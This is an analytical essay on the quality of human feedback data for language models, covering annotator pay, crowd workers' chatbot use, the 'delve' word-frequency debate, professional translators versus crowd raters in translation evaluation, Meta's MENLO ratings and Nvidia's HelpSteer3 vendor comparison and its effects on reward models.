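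Other studies have found mixed effects of pay. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites one in which higher pay significantly improved the data, one in which quality rose up to a point and then fell, and several in which quality stayed the same. Different tasks may explain some of this. Higher pay can make people more attentive, but it doesn't teach them contract law. A vendor that raises its rate from $20 to $141 may therefore get better legal judgements mainly because lawyers start to apply.

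More obviously, very low pay can lead to careless work. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) cites a 2018 study that put the average wage on Mechanical Turk at $3.13 an hour. People who need money for rent may accept badly paid tasks and then skim the instructions to raise their hourly rate.

*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed MTurk workers about the lowest pay they would accept. The median was $12 an hour and the average $13.72. Most said that both higher pay and bonuses made them try harder, but one warned that extremely high rates cause people to rush to finish as many tasks as possible before the tasks run out. A vendor could avoid this by giving each person a fixed number of tasks.

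The $12 in that survey matches Welo Data's median rate for law, medicine and finance, but the match is weak evidence of how its annotators feel. Whether pay is good depends on what else an annotator could earn. Someone who can earn $6 an hour locally may take great care to keep a $12 job, while a doctor in a rich country wouldn't apply for it. So the rate alone can't show whether Welo Data's feedback is poor.

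### When annotators hand the task to a language model

An annotator can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the work. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. The researchers trained a classifier to tell human summaries from machine-written ones, and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text.

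Several of the same researchers then repeated the exercise on Prolific. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they asked 168 people to summarise scientific abstracts on 3 July 2023. Three ways of counting gave estimates of chatbot use between 33.3% and 35.4%. The classifier marked 55% of summaries as synthetic if the worker had copied text and 9% if not, which suggests it was detecting chatbot use and not just a dull writing style.

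Neither study varied pay, so they can't show that low pay was the cause. They are also more than three years old. Chatbots have since become much better and far more common, so a figure from summer 2023 is a poor guide to how many annotators use them now.

Writing a summary is more like writing an example response than choosing between two. An annotator who is choosing can paste both responses into a chatbot and ask which is better, leaving reviewers only the choice itself to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to find unreliable annotators without knowing the right answers. The researchers tested it on simulated mixtures of good and bad annotators, using datasets that included people's ratings of pairs of model responses.

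Chatbot judgements sold as human feedback could systematically bias a reward model. Suppose people are evenly divided between a long response and a short one, but a chatbot would choose the long one 80% of the time. If a third of the judgements come from the chatbot, the long response wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher.

Annotators can defer to a model even when nobody is cheating. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected and were less accurate overall. Over half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, so this finding is based on a minority of them. It is still relevant to any vendor that shows annotators a suggested answer, and to post-editors, who always start from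 one.

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

In April 2024 the Guardian's Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overused "delve" because African annotators had passed on the word, which is common in Nigerian English, through their feedback. If he was right, hiring in countries with lower wages noticeably changed the vocabulary of a product used worldwide.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) used 26.7 million biomedical abstracts to identify 21 words, including "delve", that had become much more frequent between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT used more than human scientists did. They then checked the International Corpus of English, which collects samples from different countries, and found no evidence that any national variety favoured these words.

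That counts against the Nigerian theory but doesn't refute it, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. A word used five times per million would appear about five times in each, and a difference between three and seven occurrences could easily be chance.

Juzek and Ward found better evidence that training after the first stage played some part. They compared the basic version of Meta's Llama 2 with one that had been through fine-tuning and human feedback. The further-trained version predicted abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT more easily than human ones, while the basic version predicted them slightly less easily. The test can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of the later training, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other habits of ChatGPT's style.

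They next asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. Only 607 ratings of the relevant pairs passed the attention and speed checks, too few to detect a slight preference for the other words.

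In a later, larger experiment, Juzek and Ward (*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, 2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts to find words that the version trained on preferences used more. That version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other. They then generated many abstracts on the same topics and made 30 pairs, each with one abstract rich in such words and one with few. They paid 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, about $15 an hour to choose between the paired abstracts.

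The participants preferred the abstracts rich in these words by 52.4% to 47.6%. In a reward model, that is a lead of only about 0.1 points. But a language model can easily add such words, so a small lead might be enough to make it use them constantly.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 20 of them. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the result differs from zero, not from the 50% of an even split. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result about one and a half standard errors from an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

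The experiment also can't test the claim about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained it or the other best-known chatbot words, which people had become wary of. Nobody from Britain or the United States judged the same pairs. If Americans would also choose the wordier abstract 52% of the time, the preference isn't specific to Africa.

Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so the preference could be generational. Deadlines, rather than the annotators' English, could also be the cause, because hurried readers may treat an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

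They excluded 187 of the 400 participants, most of them for failing attention tests, so their results probably understate that hurry. They excluded this many even though the pay was $15 an hour, which is more than Welo Data's median for law, medicine and finance. A vendor with weaker checks might have kept those people's judgements.

The little public information about OpenAI's early annotators doesn't support the African theory either. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups in the small survey of InstructGPT's labellers. A fair test would give Nigerians and Americans of similar ages the same pairs, including some with "delve", the same deadline, and pay that is equally good by local standards.

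## Professional translators compared with other raters

RWS compares checking a chatbot's responses to reviewing a translation. Research on machine translation offers a way to test that comparison, because professional translators and other people have rated the same texts. The professionals found more errors and distinguished more clearly between good and mediocre translations. But this advantage may not carry over to chatbots, because most of their responses have no original text to check against.

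### How MQM turns errors into a score

The best-known comparison comes from Google. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to re-rate entries from the 2020 translation contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The translators read each segment, usually a sentence or two, beside the original and with the rest of the document in view. They highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each one a category and a severity.

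A major error, meaning one that could mislead the reader, adds 5 to the segment's score. A minor error adds 1, or only 0.1 if it concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled for anyone to list its errors scores 25, the worst possible.

Suppose a translation of a news report turns 15 million into 50 million, contains two awkward phrases and uses the wrong kind of quotation mark. A translator who notices every error gives it 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. If two other translators miss the quotation mark and one of the awkward phrases, they each give it 6, and the average of the three scores is about 6.4.

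Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it separated the systems well and produced a stable ranking. They did not measure how much each kind of error bothers readers.

### The 2020 contest, rated again

The study covered 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, including three by people for German and two for English. For each language pair, six professionals marked errors with MQM, and six other professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6. Three people from each group evaluated each segment. Crowd workers also used the 0–6 scale, but only one worker rated each segment.

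Freitag and colleagues found a low correlation between the contest's original scores and MQM for German, and a negative one for Chinese to English. The table uses the published rankings of ten translations, which make 45 pairs, and counts the pairs that each ranking puts in the same order as MQM. A random ranking would match MQM on about half.

| Raters and scale | English to German | Chinese to English |
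| --- | --- | --- |
| Original contest, 0–100 | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professional translators, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The contest had scored only nine of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, and those nine make 36 pairs. Its official scores adjust for how strict each rater was. Without that adjustment, only 9 of the 36 pairs match.

The largest change in rank was for a human translation into German that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as they could. Crowd workers in the contest ranked it last of ten, while professional translators using MQM ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' ratings would learn to prefer word-for-word translation.

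Crowd workers were not the only cause of the problems with the contest's ranking, though. In the German half, researchers and translators had done the original rating, and the crowd workers whom Freitag and colleagues hired came much closer to MQM than those raters had. The contest had collected only about 670 ratings for each German entry, and raters saw different documents for different entries, so a system could score higher because its texts were easier. In the other half, crowd workers had compared the English with a human translation instead of the Chinese original, which penalises a good translation that uses different words.

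The professionals' simple 0–6 ratings ranked the systems in almost the same order as MQM. So for choosing the best system, who did the rating mattered more than whether they marked individual errors. On single segments the two methods agreed much less, with a correlation of about 0.5, so they put roughly three in four pairs in the same order. This disagreement is a bigger problem for human feedback than for a contest between systems, because a reward model learns from individual judgements.

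The professionals also differed in strictness. For Chinese to English, the harshest gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, a wider gap than the one between human and machine translations. This had little effect on the rankings because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. Strictness also matters little in a preference judgement, since one annotator sees both responses.

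Freitag and colleagues had no independent measure of translation quality and treated the professionals' MQM scores as the standard. Other professionals may have matched those scores partly because they had similar training. Better evidence is that both groups of professionals ranked all five human translations above all the machine translations without knowing which were human. But this supports the professionals' judgment only if the human translations were better, which some researchers already doubted.

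### Lenient crowds and the dispute over human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable*, objected that the Microsoft team had given no details of the raters' linguistic expertise and no figures for how often they agreed with each other. They repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people without translation training. The professionals agreed with each other more often and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

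Toral and colleagues already had reason to doubt crowd workers' ratings. One of them, Sheila Castilho, had worked on a 2017 comparison of professionals and crowd workers in TraMOOC, a European project on translating online courses. In all 11 languages, crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did for fluency and for preserving the meaning. They also changed very little when asked to correct the translations, which makes their edits less useful as training data.

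The ratings that Freitag and colleagues collected show similar leniency. The table gives average scores on the 0–6 scale and omits the reworded German translation.

| Translations | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Into German, by people | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Into German, by machines | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Into English, by people | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Into English, by machines | 5.0 | 4.0 |

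For German, crowd workers gave human translations nearly the same scores as the professionals did, but scored machine translations 1.3 points higher. For English, crowd workers gave higher scores than the professionals to both, especially to machine translations.

Earlier studies had produced more favorable results for crowd workers. Yvette Graham and colleagues concluded in 2017 that crowd workers could evaluate machine translation on their own if someone filtered out unreliable ratings. But they had tested this on systems from 2012, whose mistakes were easier to see. By 2018 neural networks were producing fluent sentences, and a rater had to compare them closely with the original to notice that the meaning had changed. In response to two claims that machines had matched human translators, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) argued that the design of an evaluation can affect its result.

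### What more time and better pay bought

A more recent comparison, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), measured how long raters took to evaluate English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. The contest's raters had used error span annotation, which meant marking errors as major or minor, without categorizing them, and then giving a score from 0 to 100. Popov and colleagues had their own evaluators repeat this. The evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they did not need a degree or any experience of translating.

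The researchers also hired 13 professional translators, whom they chose through an editing test and an interview. This group used a more detailed scheme with error categories and five levels of severity.

| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMT contest raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Evaluators without required translation experience | about 2 min 30 s | 3.34 |
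| Professional translators | about 6 min 20 s | 4.66 |

The first two groups used nearly the same method, but the second marked five times as many errors. Selecting raters carefully and giving them more time can therefore greatly increase the number of errors marked, even without professional translators. The translators marked 40% more errors than the second group, but each segment cost about five times as much, partly because they earned twice as much per hour.

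The groups also disagreed about what counted as an error. The translators marked only 65% of the errors that the second group found. They appear to have caught 90% of those found by the contest raters, but this figure counts every segment in which the contest raters found nothing as a perfect match. The contest raters found an average of only 0.65 errors per segment, so they must have found none in many segments.

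Popov and colleagues concede that the quality of annotation "cannot be objectively measured". A longer list of errors might include matters of taste, especially when raters know their job is to find faults. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system produced one of the eight translations, but the translators' scores placed it between third and sixth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

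The translators rated two machine systems as more accurate than the human translation (83.7 and 82.4 out of 100, against 80.8), but they found the human translation the most fluent. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated translations from English into Japanese, and they rated Gemini 2.5 Pro above the human translation in all four versions of the test. In 2020, ranking human translations above machine translations was a useful sign of a good rater, but it no longer is.

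### How translation contests are judged now

WMT has moved towards expert raters over several years. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), mostly non-expert raters supplied overall scores for nearly 50 language pairs between 2015 and 2023. MQM ratings began in 2020 but covered only a few pairs. In 2024 WMT introduced error span annotation by experts.

Cost still limits how much they can judge. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest invited systems for 30 language pairs. It attracted 36 teams, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) explains that the budget covered human evaluation of about 18 systems for each pair. Those systems were chosen largely by automatic scores.

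WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system in its 2026 evaluation, except perhaps obvious failures. Raters would see several translations side by side, with fewer samples from the weaker systems as the evaluation went on.

Zouhar and colleagues had tested this side-by-side method. Professional translators spent an average of 54 seconds on each segment when they saw three translations at once, compared with 78 seconds when they saw one at a time. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points out of 100 to 17, which is still large.

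The translation trade relies on a second reader to check work, and researchers have tried the same approach with ratings. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators reviewed error markings made earlier by themselves, their colleagues or software. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an evaluator, built on a language model, that finds translation errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. Language companies that offer professional error marking therefore compete with software as well as with cheaper raters.

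Multilingual chatbot evaluation has adopted some of this. WMT's 2026 programme included a task on following instructions in several languages. In the 2025 version, language models scored responses in languages such as Lithuanian from 1 to 7, and the organisers compared these scores with human ones. The translation contest has also borrowed from chatbot evaluation, and in 2026 it began to count a failure to follow added instructions as an error.

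### MENLO: a vendor's annotators and separately hired experts

Meta's MENLO project shows how a large AI developer checks annotators in languages its staff may not speak. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of how closely chatbot responses resembled those of a native speaker. The ratings covered 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties, including Brazilian and European Portuguese and Hindi in Latin script.

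The researchers wrote prompt templates in English, and native speakers translated and adapted them. One prompt is about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Annotators then graded two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy.

Whitehouse and colleagues got most of their annotators from an outside vendor, which they don't name. They also hired experts separately to check the vendor's work.

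| | Vendor's annotators | Separately hired experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Three per variety, in 47 varieties | One per variety, in 43 varieties |
| Selection | Checks of identity and location, and the vendor's own fluency certificate | Prescreening and a 30-minute language interview |
| Preparation | The vendor's video and quizzes, then the researchers' test | Live training, then the researchers' test |
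| Contact with the researchers | One session a week | Two or three question sessions a week |

The vendor recruited "whenever possible" in places where people commonly speak the language. Neither group's hiring rules list a translation qualification, so the expert title reflects language skills and closer training, not necessarily experience as a professional translator.

Three annotators per variety would make 141 people, but the annotator counts listed for the four qualities add up to 1,934. Some people probably worked on more than one quality, and three people from a larger pool may have rated each response pair.

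To qualify, annotators had to match at least 80% of the researchers' grades on a set of examples. The examples were in English, even for annotators who would rate Thai or Swahili, so the test could measure whether they understood the grading scheme but not whether they could recognise a stilted sentence in their own language. For that, the researchers relied on the vendor's certificate or the expert's interview.

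Whitehouse and colleagues compared the vendor's grades with the experts' and used the differences to correct misunderstandings. This is similar to a reviser checking a translator's work, except that the experts graded only some of the responses. When an expert had graded a response, the researchers treated that grade as correct. They mention discrepancies, severe errors and blind spots but give no figure for the gap between the two groups, so readers can't tell whether the vendor's annotators were worse or by how much.

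The researchers also used the grades to train a language model as a judge, then used a judge of this kind as the reward model to retrain a small chatbot. In ten languages, people preferred the retrained chatbot's response in 56% of comparisons and the original's in 35%. A model judge trained on the same grades chose the retrained version more often than people did, in 70% of comparisons.

### What an agreement of 0.84 means

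Whitehouse and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.84 on a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.84 means that annotators disagreed 16% as much as they would by chance. This is high for a task that involves judging tone. In the pilot, even the researchers struggled to agree on grades for local tone in their own languages. They then rewrote the prompts and broke each quality into simpler parts.

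Agreement between annotators in the same study was less impressive. Two annotators' grades for the same response were within one point of each other in 80% of cases, up from 75% in the pilot. On a five-point scale where most grades are high, two people grading at random would be that close about 65% of the time.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Alpha for numerical scales usually measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two grades. The grades had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the average expected by chance is 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. If a fifth of the pairs differ by at least two points, the observed average is at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and alpha can't exceed 1 − 0.8 ÷ 2.88, or about 0.72. The researchers may have used another version of alpha or calculated it on different ratings.

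Alpha can also be high when individual judgements are poor. Without any training on the data, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the correct grade only 35% of the time and correctly identified the better response or a tie 41% of the time. Its reported alpha with the human annotators was still 0.81. If the researchers counted the model as one more rater in a group of people, the people's agreement with each other would have kept alpha high.

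### Judging without a source text

Part of the translation industry's method should work for chatbot responses. An annotator can highlight a grammatical mistake, a price in the wrong currency or a false claim about a public holiday, and a second person can check it. MENLO's grading scheme covers such errors, but annotators grade the whole response instead of marking each error.

Raters can check a translation against its source text, so a translator who writes 50 million for 15 million is wrong whatever the reader prefers. Other judgements have nothing comparable to a source text. When someone says they have felt stuck for weeks, one annotator may prefer a response with practical advice and another may prefer sympathy, and neither has made an error. MQM labels a reviewer's personal preferences "neutral" and gives them a weight of zero, but in human feedback those preferences may be what the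 developer wants to know.

Like Apple's guidelines, MENLO's grading scheme settles some of these questions in advance. Its top grade for fluency mentions effective use of bullet points, a convention of chatbot writing that has little to do with speaking like a native. One of its tone scales rewards responses that use special tools where relevant, such as a plugin for Reels, Meta's short-video service. Annotators in 47 language varieties could apply these rules consistently even if they didn't share the preferences behind them.

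In one published example, a student asks in Danish how to read tiny writing on their wrist during an exam. The first response refuses to help with cheating and offers study tips, and it received a 2, a "minor failure". The second suggests where to put the writing and how to practise reading it, with a reminder to check the exam rules, and received a 4. This is probably because the guidelines for a fair tone favour responses that don't preach. A Danish teacher might reverse the two grades, but an annotator who did so would lower the agreement score.

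## Translated and Scale AI: two vendors in one preference dataset

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and trains language models, named the two vendors that supplied annotators for a public dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and programming questions, all in English, and that Translated, an Italian language service provider, supplied those for 13 other languages. Meta, by contrast, didn't name the vendor that supplied most of MENLO's annotators.

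The dataset allows a rare comparison between Translated, a language service provider, and Scale AI, an AI data company, on the same task. Translated's annotators declared a clear winner less often than Scale AI's. It is hard to tell whether the vendor, the questions or the languages caused this difference. The difference affects training because Nvidia's method discards some of the milder judgements and gives the rest less weight.

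### The task and the scale

| Subset | Vendor | Pairs | Source of prompts | Extra requirement for annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | WildChat | None |
| Science | Scale AI | 4,918 | WildChat | Degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Software engineering experience |
| Multilingual | Translated | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language |

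WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. Nvidia took prompts from them and had two models answer each one, choosing from 17 that were popular in August 2024.

Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), where 1 in either direction means slightly better and 2 means better. They could not choose zero, though they could declare both responses invalid. They could search the web but not use a language model.

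The guidelines link the strength of a preference to the gap in helpfulness scores. "Slightly better" allows a gap of up to one point, "better" a gap of one or two, and "much better" a gap of two or more. Because these ranges overlap, an annotator who scores two responses to a Spanish request for a Seville itinerary 4 and 3 can call the first either slightly better or better. Two vendors could therefore train annotators to use the scale differently without breaking Nvidia's rules.

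### What the vendors say about pay and appeals

Wang and colleagues describe each vendor's policies but give no hourly rate for either. They report that Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and regional living costs, and displays the rates on its platform. Annotators can contact a support team at any hour or report concerns anonymously, and specialists review pay disputes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Nvidia's previous dataset, contains almost the same statement about Scale AI, so it appears to be standard text from the vendor rather than a finding about this project.

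Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. The company limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs to reduce the unpaid time they spend looking for work. Under its contracts, annotators keep their right to take legal action. They can also appeal bad reviews, ratings and disciplinary decisions.

These protections are reasonable, but nobody outside the companies appears to have checked how they worked on this project. Workers on Scale AI's Outlier platform described unpaid hours to AlgorithmWatch, which is a reason for caution.

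### How filtering raises agreement

Three to five people judged each pair independently. Nvidia removed any pair in which at least one of them had called both responses invalid, then kept the three judgements closest to each other. If those three differed by more than two points, it removed the pair. Otherwise it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number.

| The three closest judgements | Result | Use in reward model training |
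| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 3 | Average 2.33, rounded to 2 | Used, with a strength of 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | Average 1.33, rounded to 1 | Used, with a strength of 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | Average 0.33, rounded to 0 | Left out, but still in the public data |
| 2, 2, −1 | Gap of three points | Removed from the dataset |

Nvidia had a practical reason to drop outliers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on written feedback for the same prompts, explains that an annotator who disagreed sharply with four others was usually mistaken. This makes sense for a factual error that most people caught, but less so when the four share a taste that the fifth doesn't.

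The filter also accounts for much of the agreement. Since no one can choose zero, three people who disagree about the winner can stay within two points of each other only if they split between 1 and −1. Every pair with three judgements and a non-zero score therefore has a unanimous winner.

Nvidia measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as MENLO's alpha and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the previous dataset, kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements, 0.843 after the same kind of filtering and 0.878 once ties were also removed. Wang and colleagues give no raw figure for either vendor in HelpSteer3-Preference, so the high agreement they report is weak evidence of how often annotators agreed before filtering.

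The filter can also mislead later users of the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether the strength of some annotators' preference predicts which response another annotator chose. For medium and strong preferences, the prediction was right every time, but the filter guarantees this. If two annotators average more than 1 in one direction, anyone who chose the other response is more than two points from at least one of them, and Nvidia has already removed the pair. The paper warns that the result doesn't imply universal agreement or establish that the steps on the scale are equal.

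### Translated's annotators gave milder judgements

The most common scores are near −2 and 2 in all three of Scale AI's subsets, but cluster around 0 in Translated's. The average score is close to 0 in every subset, so the standard deviation shows roughly how far a typical judgement is from a tie.

| Data | Vendor | Standard deviation | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Scale AI | 2.04 | 0.896 |
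| Science | Scale AI | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | 1.92 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 1.70 | 0.857 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | 1.72 | 0.843 with ties, 0.878 without |

The narrower range of scores in Translated's subset can explain its lower kappa, which does not necessarily mean less careful work. Kappa, like alpha, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is smaller when scores vary less. Measured as the average squared gap between two people's scores, chance disagreement is about 2 × 2.04² = 8.3 for Scale AI's general subset and 2 × 1.70² = 5.8 for Translated's multilingual one. Scale AI's kappa of 0.896 means that observed disagreement was 10.4% of the chance level, or 0.87, and Translated's kappa of 0.857 means that it was 14.3%, or 0.83. Translated's annotators were therefore about as far apart as Scale AI's.

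This is only an estimate because the published standard deviations describe averaged scores, not individual ones. The filter also prevents large gaps for both vendors.

The filter probably also exaggerates the contrast between the vendors. Suppose three annotators from each vendor split two to one over similar pairs. If Scale AI's annotators give 2, 2 and −2, the filter removes the pair. If Translated's give 1, 1 and −1, the pair stays and counts as a tie. The filter therefore hides disagreement among people who use strong scores but lets disagreement among people who use mild ones add to the peak at zero. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were removed from each subset, which would show how much this matters.

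### Vendor habits or easier questions?

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier. The ShareGPT conversations date from before April 2023, when ChatGPT was weaker in languages other than English, so users may have asked it for simpler things. If both models can handle a request, neither response is much better than the other.

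Nvidia's prompt selection supports the idea that difficulty mattered. The company chose more complex prompts for the general and science subsets but selected code and multilingual prompts only by language. In the companion paper, Wang and colleagues describe the multilingual prompts as mostly straightforward and seldom needing much fact-checking.

The code subset is hard to explain by the source of the prompts alone. Its prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Nvidia didn't select them for complexity either, yet Scale AI's annotators gave clear preferences. Code may be a special case, though, because a program that runs is better than one that crashes, while two polite emails in Korean may differ only in tone.

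The previous dataset is evidence against the vendor explanation. Scale AI's annotators judged all of it, using ShareGPT prompts. Their scores peaked at zero, with almost the same spread as Translated's, and about 22% of the pairs ended up as ties. A fixed habit of Scale AI's annotators therefore does not explain why the company's later judgements were stronger.

Nvidia had changed its guidelines in between. The older ones defined each preference strength in words, such as "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, without tying it to a gap in helpfulness scores. Even so, 93.4% of strong preferences in the older data came with a gap of three or four points. The new guidelines allow "much better" for a gap of two points or more. This could have pushed Scale AI's annotators towards stronger preferences, but Translated's annotators also worked under the new guidelines, so the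 change can't explain the difference between the vendors by itself.

Easier prompts are therefore a somewhat better explanation for the mild judgements than vendor habits. Ordinary ShareGPT questions produced mild judgements from both companies, while code and deliberately complex questions produced strong ones. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the 17 models included some very small ones, which would be expected to write noticeably worse Korean or Polish than the large ones, and that should have made it easier to pick a winner.

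Annotators' incentives could also matter. Translated lets people appeal against bad ratings, so someone must be rating them. If the ratings depend on agreement with colleagues, an unsure annotator is safer giving a mild score. When a colleague answers −1, for example, an answer of 1 is two points away and an answer of 2 is three. Scale AI may well rate its annotators similarly, but neither company's method is public.

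Scale AI's annotators judged only English and Translated's judged only other languages, so any difference between their judgments could come from the vendor, the language or the annotators' countries. Translated's annotators had to know English anyway, so both companies could have judged the same few hundred English pairs, which would have separated the effect of the vendor from the effects of language and country.

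In MultiPref, a dataset analysed in *Whose Gold?* (2026), two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 comparisons. Only 27.6% of the comparisons had agreement within both pairs, and *Whose Gold?* reports large disagreement between the groups on individual items. It also found few public datasets that keep each annotator's answers.

According to NVIDIA's description, HelpSteer3-Preference keeps up to three individual judgements for each pair, along with the language. This allows a partial test of whether a company-wide habit explains a vendor's scores. That explanation would be unlikely if Translated's German annotators gave strong scores and its Chinese annotators gave mild ones.

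### What a mild judgement is worth in training

Nvidia excludes ties when training its reward models. A pair counts as a tie even if two annotators find response B slightly better and only one finds A slightly better. Nvidia's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for direct preference optimization, keeps ties but uses the same text as both the preferred and the rejected response. The model therefore learns no preference from them, just as it would learn none from a translation that an editor left unchanged.

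Milder judgements that survive also count for less. Nvidia trained its standard reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry penalty that multiplies it by the strength of the preference, m:

−m × log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the two responses start with equal scores, the penalty is 0.69 for "slightly better", 1.39 for "better" and 2.08 for "much better". A "much better" pair therefore has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" one. Wang and colleagues had tested this formula on the previous dataset, where it scored 92.7% on a benchmark called RewardBench. A version that ignored strength scored 91.5%, as did one that demanded a larger gap between the two responses' scores for stronger preferences. So strength seems to carry useful information, at least among annotators from one vendor.

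Weighting judgements by strength is riskier when a dataset combines two vendors, because the vendor whose annotators use stronger words has more influence, even if they are no surer of their choices. Doubling every weight would not change the best-fitting scores, since only the relative weights matter. But suppose Scale AI's annotators choose the longer response in 60 pairs, with a strength of 2, and Translated's choose the shorter in 60 similar pairs, with a strength of 1. Neither length would have an advantage without weights, but with them the longer response gets 120 of the 180 units of weight, and the reward model scores it about 0.7 points higher.

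### How the multilingual reward model performed

Translated's data was still useful despite its mild judgements. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on Scale AI's three subsets, one on Translated's data, and one on all the data. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of questions in which a reward model must pick the better response. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

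| Test | Scale AI's subsets | Translated's subset | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9 | 82.4 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 92.1 | 86.5 | 89.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 71.1 | 80.0 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench | 73.7 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Translated's data produced the best overall result on RM-Bench with about a quarter as many pairs. It did worse on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Combining the two vendors' data gave worse results on both tests than using either vendor's data alone.

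The difference may come from how the two models handle hard questions in RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. When both responses were short, the models were almost equally accurate, at 84.6% with Scale AI's data and 84.7% with Translated's. When the wrong response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% with Scale AI's data but only to 78.3% with Translated's.

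The judgements show the same pattern, with the responses that Scale AI's annotators preferred being 9% to 19% longer than the ones they rejected, compared with 4% for Translated's. One possible reason is that the guidelines tell annotators to slightly prefer the shorter response when they consider two tied. If Translated's annotators saw more near-ties, this rule would have applied more often and offset some of the usual preference for length.

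The effect grew when Nvidia used the reward models to train a chatbot. It started from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users.

| Chatbot | Arena Hard score | Average length of response, in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 87.0 | 10,203 |
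| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 69.8 | 2,946 |

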